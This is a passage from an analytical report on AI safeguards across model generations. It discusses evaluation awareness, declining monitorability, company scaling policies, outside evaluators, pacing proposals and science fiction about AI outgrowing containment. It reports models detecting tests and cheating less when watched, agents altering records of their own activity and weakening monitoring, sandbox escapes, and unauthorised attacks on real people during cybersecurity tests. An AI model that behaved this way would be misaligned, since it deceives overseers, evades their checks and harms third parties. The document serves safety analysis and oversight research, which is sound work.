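The developers' findings agree with AISI's. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and that OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The chain of thought was therefore still informative, though less so than in earlier models.

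### Models that suspect a test

In another of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

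Safety tests can predict how a model will behave in real use only if it behaves much the same in both settings. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 1,000 runs, misbehaviour can appear in only the other 40, and there is a 67 per cent chance that it appears in none of them. If the model never suspected a test, testers would almost certainly see several cases in 1,000 runs.

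A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent figure does not measure how much that suspicion changed the results. Anthropic uses a narrower measure. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine records of its tests, and a judge scores whether the model both treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of records that met this standard for four models: 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

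cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap, because a model that suspects a test might act more carefully, or might take risks because it thinks nothing is real.

Two recent experiments directly tested whether telling models they are being evaluated changes their behaviour, with different results. In one, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).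 The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false.

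These findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment revealed to the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which was part of the purpose. If a model's behaviour depends on its guess about a test's purpose, the test can overstate the risk when the model guesses wrong and understate it when the model guesses right. More capable models will presumably guess right more often, so later tests could understate the risk more often. Nobody has yet shown this across several generations.

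### Later models that behaved better

Some comparisons between generations are more encouraging. Anthropic and AISI each investigated Mythos 5's behaviour in a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. Both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

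In AISI's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at getting out. AISI asked the models to try, so the results measure ability more than inclination. Better behaviour would not conflict with them, because a new model can be better at escaping than the last one but less inclined to do it. Its good behaviour then depends more on its training than on the sandbox, and a later model with the same ability but worse training could get out more often.

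Awareness of being tested could plausibly explain at least some of the improvement. As cheema notes, Anthropic's investigations found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models, and the company acknowledges that this affects its confidence in their safety. In environments that tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice thinks that it lies and takes advantage of weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The improvement may be largely confined to situations that the model can recognise as tests.

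OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction on a related test. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks during simulated cybersecurity tasks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test ran without the filters that normally block such activity, so it measured what the models attempt rather than what a released product would allow. Together with the results for Claude models, this suggests that more capable models do not consistently behave better or worse. Much probably depends on how each company trains each model.

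Safeguards have also improved between generations. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. In one comparison, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours from one generation to the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable, however. The comparison also pitted safeguards against human attackers, so it does not measure how well the same safeguards would hold against a more capable model.

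### Two readings of the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another took part in a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). That month, models in one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test but caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

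Some observers see these events as evidence that containment is falling behind AI capabilities. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people cannot contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI.

Anthropic's experience supports the point about detection. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during other tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found three of them in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and staff discovered the fourth in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further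 cases as serious. People could not have read that many records, so the reassurance depends on one AI's review of others.

Tests before release had also given limited warning. In *Claude Fable 5*, a report released with that generation in June, Anthropic rated the behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models. A month later, Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case in AISI's incident. The report had warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but its overall rating gave much less idea of how far the model might go.

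The other reading is that the tests were at fault. Anthropic notes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In Anthropic's four other incidents, an outside partner had built the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. All of these tests were connected to the internet, so none relied on a barrier as simple as an unplugged cable.

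If poor test design was the cause, better engineering should help, and UK AISI acted on that assumption. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Staff then tightened internet access controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered their test design. AISI resumed most of its testing about two months after disclosing the incident.

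Poor engineering does not explain the models' behaviour, however. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks the setting is simulated.

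The two readings are compatible, and Anthropic accepts parts of both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The damage from an engineering mistake also depends on how capable the model is. A model that cannot break into anything does little damage if it is accidentally connected to the internet, but a more capable one may do a great deal. Each new generation could therefore make engineering mistakes more dangerous, even if engineers kept making them at the same rate.

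The incidents provide little support for the middle claim. None of the five involved a stronger model defeating a barrier that had contained earlier ones. People had left internet access open, on purpose in AISI's test and by mistake in the other four.

### Why the generations are hard to compare

The comparisons cover very few generations. AISI's test of unauthorised attacks, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra with only two earlier OpenAI models. With so few models, nobody can tell a lasting trend from ordinary differences between one model and the next. Generations are also only months apart, so the models in these comparisons may have more in common with one another than with later systems.

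Models and safeguards have also changed at the same time. After the incidents, Anthropic revised its training and security practices, and AISI rebuilt its test environment. If there are fewer incidents over the next year, the reason could be better models, better barriers or fewer risky tests. To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to keep one sandbox, one monitor and one team of reviewers unchanged, and test each new generation of models with them. AISI's simulated escapes come close to this, but nobody has done it with a safeguard in real use. A company would have good reason to refuse, since it would have to leave a weakening safeguard in place to see when it failed.

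Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they could not check the report against the company's underlying records. Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable because a company that discloses more incidents can look less safe than one that discloses fewer.

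Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Either would weaken the inference from earlier models to later ones, as would a treacherous turn of the kind Bostrom described. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

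## Can safeguards be tightened with each generation?

AI companies mainly answer the argument about fixed schemes by no longer using them. A company describes a capability tier in advance, tests its models for signs of those capabilities, and adds stronger safeguards as the models approach that tier. If this worked every time, the middle claim could be true and no harm would follow.

To tighten safeguards with each generation, a company needs a test that detects when a model is approaching a capability tier, a safeguard ready for that tier, enough time to install it, and the willingness to stop if the safeguard is missing.

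### Three company frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023. That version matched levels of capability with required safeguards, called *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

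The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and relies much less on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for a set of existing protections, such as filters that block help with biological weapons. For future models, it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and now describes what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold, such as that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

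This makes the policy more flexible but harder to enforce. Outsiders could in principle check whether a company has installed a particular control, but reasonable people can disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and would like independent bodies to judge such arguments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which AI could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" tier needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It also published a companion document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose risk tiers include one for loss of control.

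The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the company more room to release risky models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

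Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches these levels, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

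### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research matters most for successive generations, because AI that speeds up research also shortens the time until the next model. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases, one of which is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

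In the second, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best sustained pace it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the rate of progress would bring two years' gains in one, an 81-fold increase.

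Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had reached this point. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July, it changed the definition so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. In its August risk report, it estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two.

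METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

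Zinner also traces the change in Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold by itself. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

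Relying on a forecast was sensible, because a company that waits for test results to show a faster trend will learn about it late. But the warning may still have come late. If the factor was already 1.97 in July, Anthropic had almost no margin left four months before the announcement. In the filing, Anthropic also does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders cannot judge the forecast.

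At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' aims, and risk reports with outside review. It prepared some of this early, launching the security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways past its own filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. But that system tests filters against biological weapons, so it offers little evidence that people can oversee AI systems doing research.

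Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders, up to its chief executive, could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, so it has reached a threshold at which its own commitments fall short of what it thinks the industry needs.

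### How early do the tests have to come?

Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer. Tests were supposed to show that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a company keeps this buffer and tests its models every six months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples between tests, and the buffer is large enough. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows ninefold between tests, so a model could pass one test and be well past the danger threshold before the next. Testing every three months would reduce the growth between tests to threefold again.

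In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests. The new policy also required testing whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. At the doubled growth rate in this example, that rule would trigger a full round of tests about every four months rather than six. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure.

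The tests may be becoming less useful. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups, which is reasonable, but the old rule had forced the company to plan one level ahead.

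### Would a company stop?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, including Anthropic's. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to halt unilaterally. It argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

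Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had violated its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth much. The timing strengthens their case, because a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise nine months before announcing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

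The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a model beyond the automated-research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safety measures, even if that means a delay. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless or secretive, which is the situation Vinge worried about. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

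In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow.

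These steps show that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic calls them experiments and can end them when it likes. The release pause also does little about automated research, because Anthropic can keep using unreleased models internally.

### Checks from outside

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to misjudge a threshold in its own favour. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues had reviewed Anthropic's risk report under older terms, which included a veto.

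OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access helps evaluators more than it helps the public. METR studied research at Anthropic and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but because of redactions, readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Evaluators also cannot stop a company that ignores them.

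The European Union can tighten safeguards with each generation of AI. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the technology news site The Next Web reported that month. The power to restrict market access is probably the stronger deterrent, because a leading developer might accept a fine to stay ahead. The Next Web also reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little control over a model before its release.

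In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI. According to Parekh, government or licensed testers could then block internal training as well as releases.

### Slowing the sequence

A company can also gain time to tighten safeguards by delaying the next generation. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He now proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

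In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day version far too short. He calculates that if six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, 14 days for each would give us only 84 more days.

How much a wait helps depends on how quickly new generations arrive. With a new model every six months, 14 days is about 8 per cent of the time until the next one, while 60 to 90 days is a third to a half. If AI research sped up until models arrived every two months, a 90-day wait would last longer than a generation, so no model could help build its immediate successor. The wait would then limit the feedback loop much more than it does today. Progress would still continue, because researchers could use older models.

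According to Parekh, companies could use the new model for safety and security during the two-week wait. This may be the plan's best feature, since each generation would work on safeguards before working on its successor. But two weeks is very little time to redesign a safeguard, even with a better AI's help.

Chan and colleagues recommend a broader set of measures in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Governments would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Companies would automate research only in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Governments would also prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments, which they would need to do in advance because an acceleration may be obvious only when little time remains.

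Isolation protects the outside world during the research. But the research is meant to produce a better model, which the company will eventually want to release. A misaligned AI researcher could therefore affect the outside world through the model it helped to build, much as Agent-4 planned to do through Agent-5. People would still have to check that model before it left the isolated network.

A speed limit also needs an agreed way to measure speed. Anthropic and METR had access to the same internal figures but could not say with confidence whether progress had doubled. A company facing a legal penalty would have more reason to dispute the measurement.

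Computing power is easier to measure. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits on how much of it anyone may use to train or run an AI system. The training limit would restrict how capable an AI could become, and the running limit how fast it could operate. Governments would enforce these limits through law and through security features in AI chips, which only a few companies make. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

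An unchanging limit on training compute is also a fixed safeguard, so advances in AI could outpace it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or at least be ready to lower it when algorithms improved.

### Competition, verification and lost benefits

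Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If there were two generations a year, each required a 90-day wait, and China did not slow down, that lead would disappear in one to two years. This is a worst case, since research would not stop completely during each wait, but it shows why Amodei combines his plan with tighter export controls and talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. However, he doubts that Anthropic can improve the industry by example, as Amodei hopes, because Anthropic's attempt to lead also encourages others to race.

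Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He favours stopping unilaterally and raising public awareness. Stopping might achieve little if rivals carried on, so the case for it depends largely on whether it would persuade governments or other companies to act. Nobody knows whether it would, but it would be hard to accuse a leading company that gave up its position of exaggerating the danger for profit.

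Each proposal poses a different verification problem. Inspectors can count chips, which are easier to track because few companies make them. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to know what a company's AI systems were working on, and the same improvement to a debugging tool could help both safety and capability research. Embedded evaluators might be able to distinguish the two kinds of research inside a cooperative company. Checking a rival country would be much harder, so Chan and colleagues want researchers to develop verification tools before governments need an agreement.

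Delay also means lost benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to bring major advances in medicine. Aguirre replies that people can get most of these benefits from "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AlphaFold shows that this can work for some scientific problems. It is less clear whether it can work for most of them, and customers will often pay more for a system that can also plan and act by itself.

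Aguirre's plan is also the only one of these that would clearly help if the strong claim is true. Better tests and longer waits help only if someone eventually develops an adequate safeguard, whereas his limits are meant to keep anyone from building a system that no safeguard could contain.

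## How has fiction treated successive generations of AI?

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), police enforce a legal limit on how capable AI can become, like the one Aguirre wants. Other science-fiction writers have imagined AI restrained by sealed enclosures, built-in loyalty or the laws of physics. Each plot depends on assumptions about the abilities and goals of a more capable generation.

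### A legal ceiling

In Gibson's future, companies and rich families may own AIs, but no AI may improve itself past a legal limit. An agency called the Turing Registry enforces the limit. One character explains that every AI has, in effect, a shotgun wired to its forehead, and that the Turing police will wipe any AI that starts looking for ways to become smarter.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the Tessier-Ashpool family owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, which would exceed the legal limit on AI intelligence if they joined. The novel therefore has only two generations, the separate AIs and the mind they form together. Wintermute wants the merger but can't complete it alone, because somebody has to speak a password that its design prevents it from knowing. It blackmails a hacker, Case, into attacking the software that keeps the AIs apart, and uses a mercenary, Molly, to reach a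 family member who knows the password. The Turing police, who enforce the limit, find out and arrest Case, but Wintermute kills the three officers. The merged mind has little interest in people. It tells Case that it has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri.

In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the legal ceiling on AI fails because people help Wintermute past it. Marie-France Tessier, a member of the family that owns Wintermute, had arranged from the start for it to have an urge to merge. A real limit would also have to bind the people who build AI, as well as the machines. It might have the same loophole as Gibson's law, which lets two legal AIs combine into an illegal one. A cap on each training run would not by itself stop a developer from joining several permitted systems into something more capable.

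### Creations that outgrow their maker's enclosure

Theodore Sturgeon's *Microcosmic God* (1941) is about living creatures, but it has the same structure as many later stories about AI. Kidder, a biochemist on a private island, loses patience with the slow pace of human invention and creates the Neoterics, tiny intelligent beings that live so fast that many generations pass in a short time. He makes groups of them compete and sends them instructions by teletype, which they come to regard as divine. He kills half of them to show his power.

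Kidder keeps the Neoterics in a sealed environment and controls them through fear and worship, and they never break any of these restraints. The danger comes from his banker, Conant, who takes over the island to exploit a power source the Neoterics designed, and then tries to kill Kidder. Kidder asks the Neoterics for protection, and they put an impenetrable shield around his home. Years later, the shield is still there, the Neoterics have advanced far beyond human technology, and nobody outside knows whether Kidder is alive.

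Amazing Stories' *Retro Read* describes the story as a thinly disguised morality tale and notes that Kidder wants his discoveries to keep the world away from him. The shield does this, but it also ends any chance of outside oversight. The plot depends on the Neoterics continuing to obey a maker they have far surpassed. Sturgeon gives them a religious reason to obey, but doesn't say how long it would last.

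In *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff runs a similar experiment in a computer, using an extremely fast processor to simulate a world where he evolves crab-like creatures called Phites. His team repeatedly erases species that look unpromising, including ten million Phites in one cull. When the survivors begin to talk and to grieve, Daniel makes them immortal. They then advance by redesigning their own brains, so a new generation is an improved version of the same individuals.

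Daniel changes his oversight over time. He stops time in the simulation and gives his staff 18 months to write software, nicknamed the Thought Police, that monitors what the Phites say and suppresses ideas he dislikes. The software works until the Phites improve their brains and adopt a language it cannot follow. The staff stop time again, hire a dozen more linguists and spend six months on the problem without success.

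Daniel then restarts the simulation because competitors are catching up. He settles for a kind of nested oversight, in which the improved Phites explain their discoveries to those who keep their old brains and language. He also recruits an improved Phite, Primo, as an informant, but before long Primo has trouble following the specialists too.

At full speed, the Phites think millions of times faster than people, like the prisoner in Vinge's locked house. Unlike that prisoner's masters, Daniel can pause their simulation for as long as he likes. The Phites never defeat this control, but Daniel chooses not to use it after he gives them access to a laboratory in the real world, where he wants them to design a bigger computer. He forbids his staff to slow the simulation in case this spoils the experiments. His six atomic physicists then have to follow the work of about a thousand times as many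 Phites.

The Thought Police are ready to stop the Phites from taking the obvious escape route, which is to copy themselves out through the laboratory's data link. The Phites instead create a small new universe and take the processors into it, leaving Daniel with burns over 60 per cent of his body. The Thought Police had not prepared for this because they did not know it was possible.

Of these stories, this one best illustrates why a list of forbidden actions may not contain a more capable system. However, the escape depends on Daniel giving the Phites a laboratory and on physics allowing them to make a universe on its bench. If physics didn't allow that, they would have needed another way out, and there might not have been one.

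A review quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) praises the Phites for finding "a third way". They neither serve their maker, Daniel, nor try to destroy him. Nothing in the story suggests that they hate him, but the story doesn't reveal whether they knew or cared that leaving would injure him.

### A numbered series that leaves its purpose behind

In "Golem XIV", part of *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem gives a mock history of American military computers. He published the opening in 1973 and the complete version in 1981. In the story, a computer network breeds 65 generations of machine intelligence in barely a decade, or roughly one every eight weeks. The Pentagon plans to keep replacing each model with a superior one so that its strategist will always be better than the Soviet one.

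The designers rely mainly on built-in loyalty, trying to make obedience and the national interest as basic to the machines as biological urges are to people. A professor warns that a sufficiently advanced computer may question any value its designers instil, but officials dismiss the warning. In 2019, a machine built to study ethical behaviour resists attempts to subvert its values in tests. The first Golem enters service the next year with little public protest.

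A Pentagon programme spends $276 billion on military computers and ends up with a set of philosophers. Golem VI commands military exercises successfully. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and the Pentagon eventually has it dismantled. The factory rejects Golem XIII because of a mental defect. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and doesn't change its mind when the staff threaten to dismantle it. An even more powerful machine, Honest Annie, completes nine months of education and then stops answering anyone.

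The Pentagon could infer little about the later machines from the earlier ones' good results, and tests of real models raise the same worry. But Lem's machines do not closely follow Bostrom's treacherous turn. Golem XIV refuses openly and accepts the risk of destruction, though it hides its own development. A retired general explains that its builders could not directly build a mind greater than their own, so they made an "embryo" that would improve itself. It gradually took over its own construction without telling them, and they lost every means of controlling it.

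Lem.pl reproduces the instructions for people who visit Golem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the Pentagon sends it after the scandal. According to these instructions, nobody fully understands Golem's structure because it has rebuilt itself repeatedly. An inspector who had approved the original design would know little about the current machine.

Lem's plot depends on a mind outgrowing the aims its makers gave it once it becomes intelligent enough. A witness at the inquiry says that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave". Many safety researchers disagree and think a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If they are right, a very capable Golem could have remained devoted to winning wars.

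One of the fictional scientists thinks humanity is safe because Golem is curious and has no interest in power. This is not very reassuring, since a curious mind can always benefit from more resources. Golem persuades its hosts to rebuild the roof above it, and specialists suspect it wants room to grow.

Honest Annie is a better example of the danger from an indifferent machine. A secret group tries to destroy both computers, but a series of accidents stops every attempt, and four members die. A scientist who knew Golem suspects that Annie caused the accidents, and compares her attitude to that of a person swatting flies. He thinks Golem regarded force as pointless and would have handled the plotters more subtly. Both machines soon fall silent for good. He never learns whether they left on some kind of journey or destroyed themselves while trying to advance further.

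### Minds that lower ones cannot understand

Some of Golem's colleagues think people, Golem and Honest Annie represent three ascending levels of intellect. A fictional encyclopaedia elsewhere in Lem's book describes a hierarchy of languages to match such levels. By its estimate, one sentence in the language Golem mostly uses would take about 135 years to say in a human one, so a translation exists in principle, but no human reviewer could finish hearing it. Golem can reach 18 levels above human language and has calculated that there are five more it can't reach.

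Overseers in this position would have to rely on summaries. They would need a reason to trust whoever wrote the summaries, because they couldn't compare them with the original.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), published a year before his essay on the singularity, Vinge makes levels of intelligence part of the galaxy's physics. Nothing much more intelligent than a person can exist in the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. Better computers work further out, in the Beyond, and superhuman minds called Powers live past that, in the Transcend. A civilisation can therefore reach a higher level by moving outwards, but physics still limits those who stay behind.

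In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), human researchers explore an ancient archive at the edge of the Transcend, the region of the galaxy where superintelligent beings called Powers can exist. They wake a hostile Power, the Blight, which takes over whole civilisations and kills another Power. The heroes stop it with an ancient device, the Countermeasure, which expands the Slow Zone, a region where superintelligence is impossible, until it covers the Blight.

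The Slow Zone limits thought in every mind, however intelligent, so a fixed restraint succeeds completely. It resembles a safeguard with no headroom, such as an unplugged cable, except that it stops the AI from thinking as well as acting. But the people in the novel didn't invent the Countermeasure and don't understand it, and it cuts off many innocent civilisations along with the Blight. Nothing like the Zones exists in known physics, so the novel offers no model for a safeguard that people could build.

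Orion's Arm, a shared fictional world that volunteers have developed online since 2000, ranks minds on a numbered scale, from ordinary humans at level zero to the greatest known minds at level six. The contributors call these levels "toposophic", a word that also appears in Lem's account of Golem. Minds at one level can't really understand those above it, and moving up is dangerous even for the mind that attempts it.

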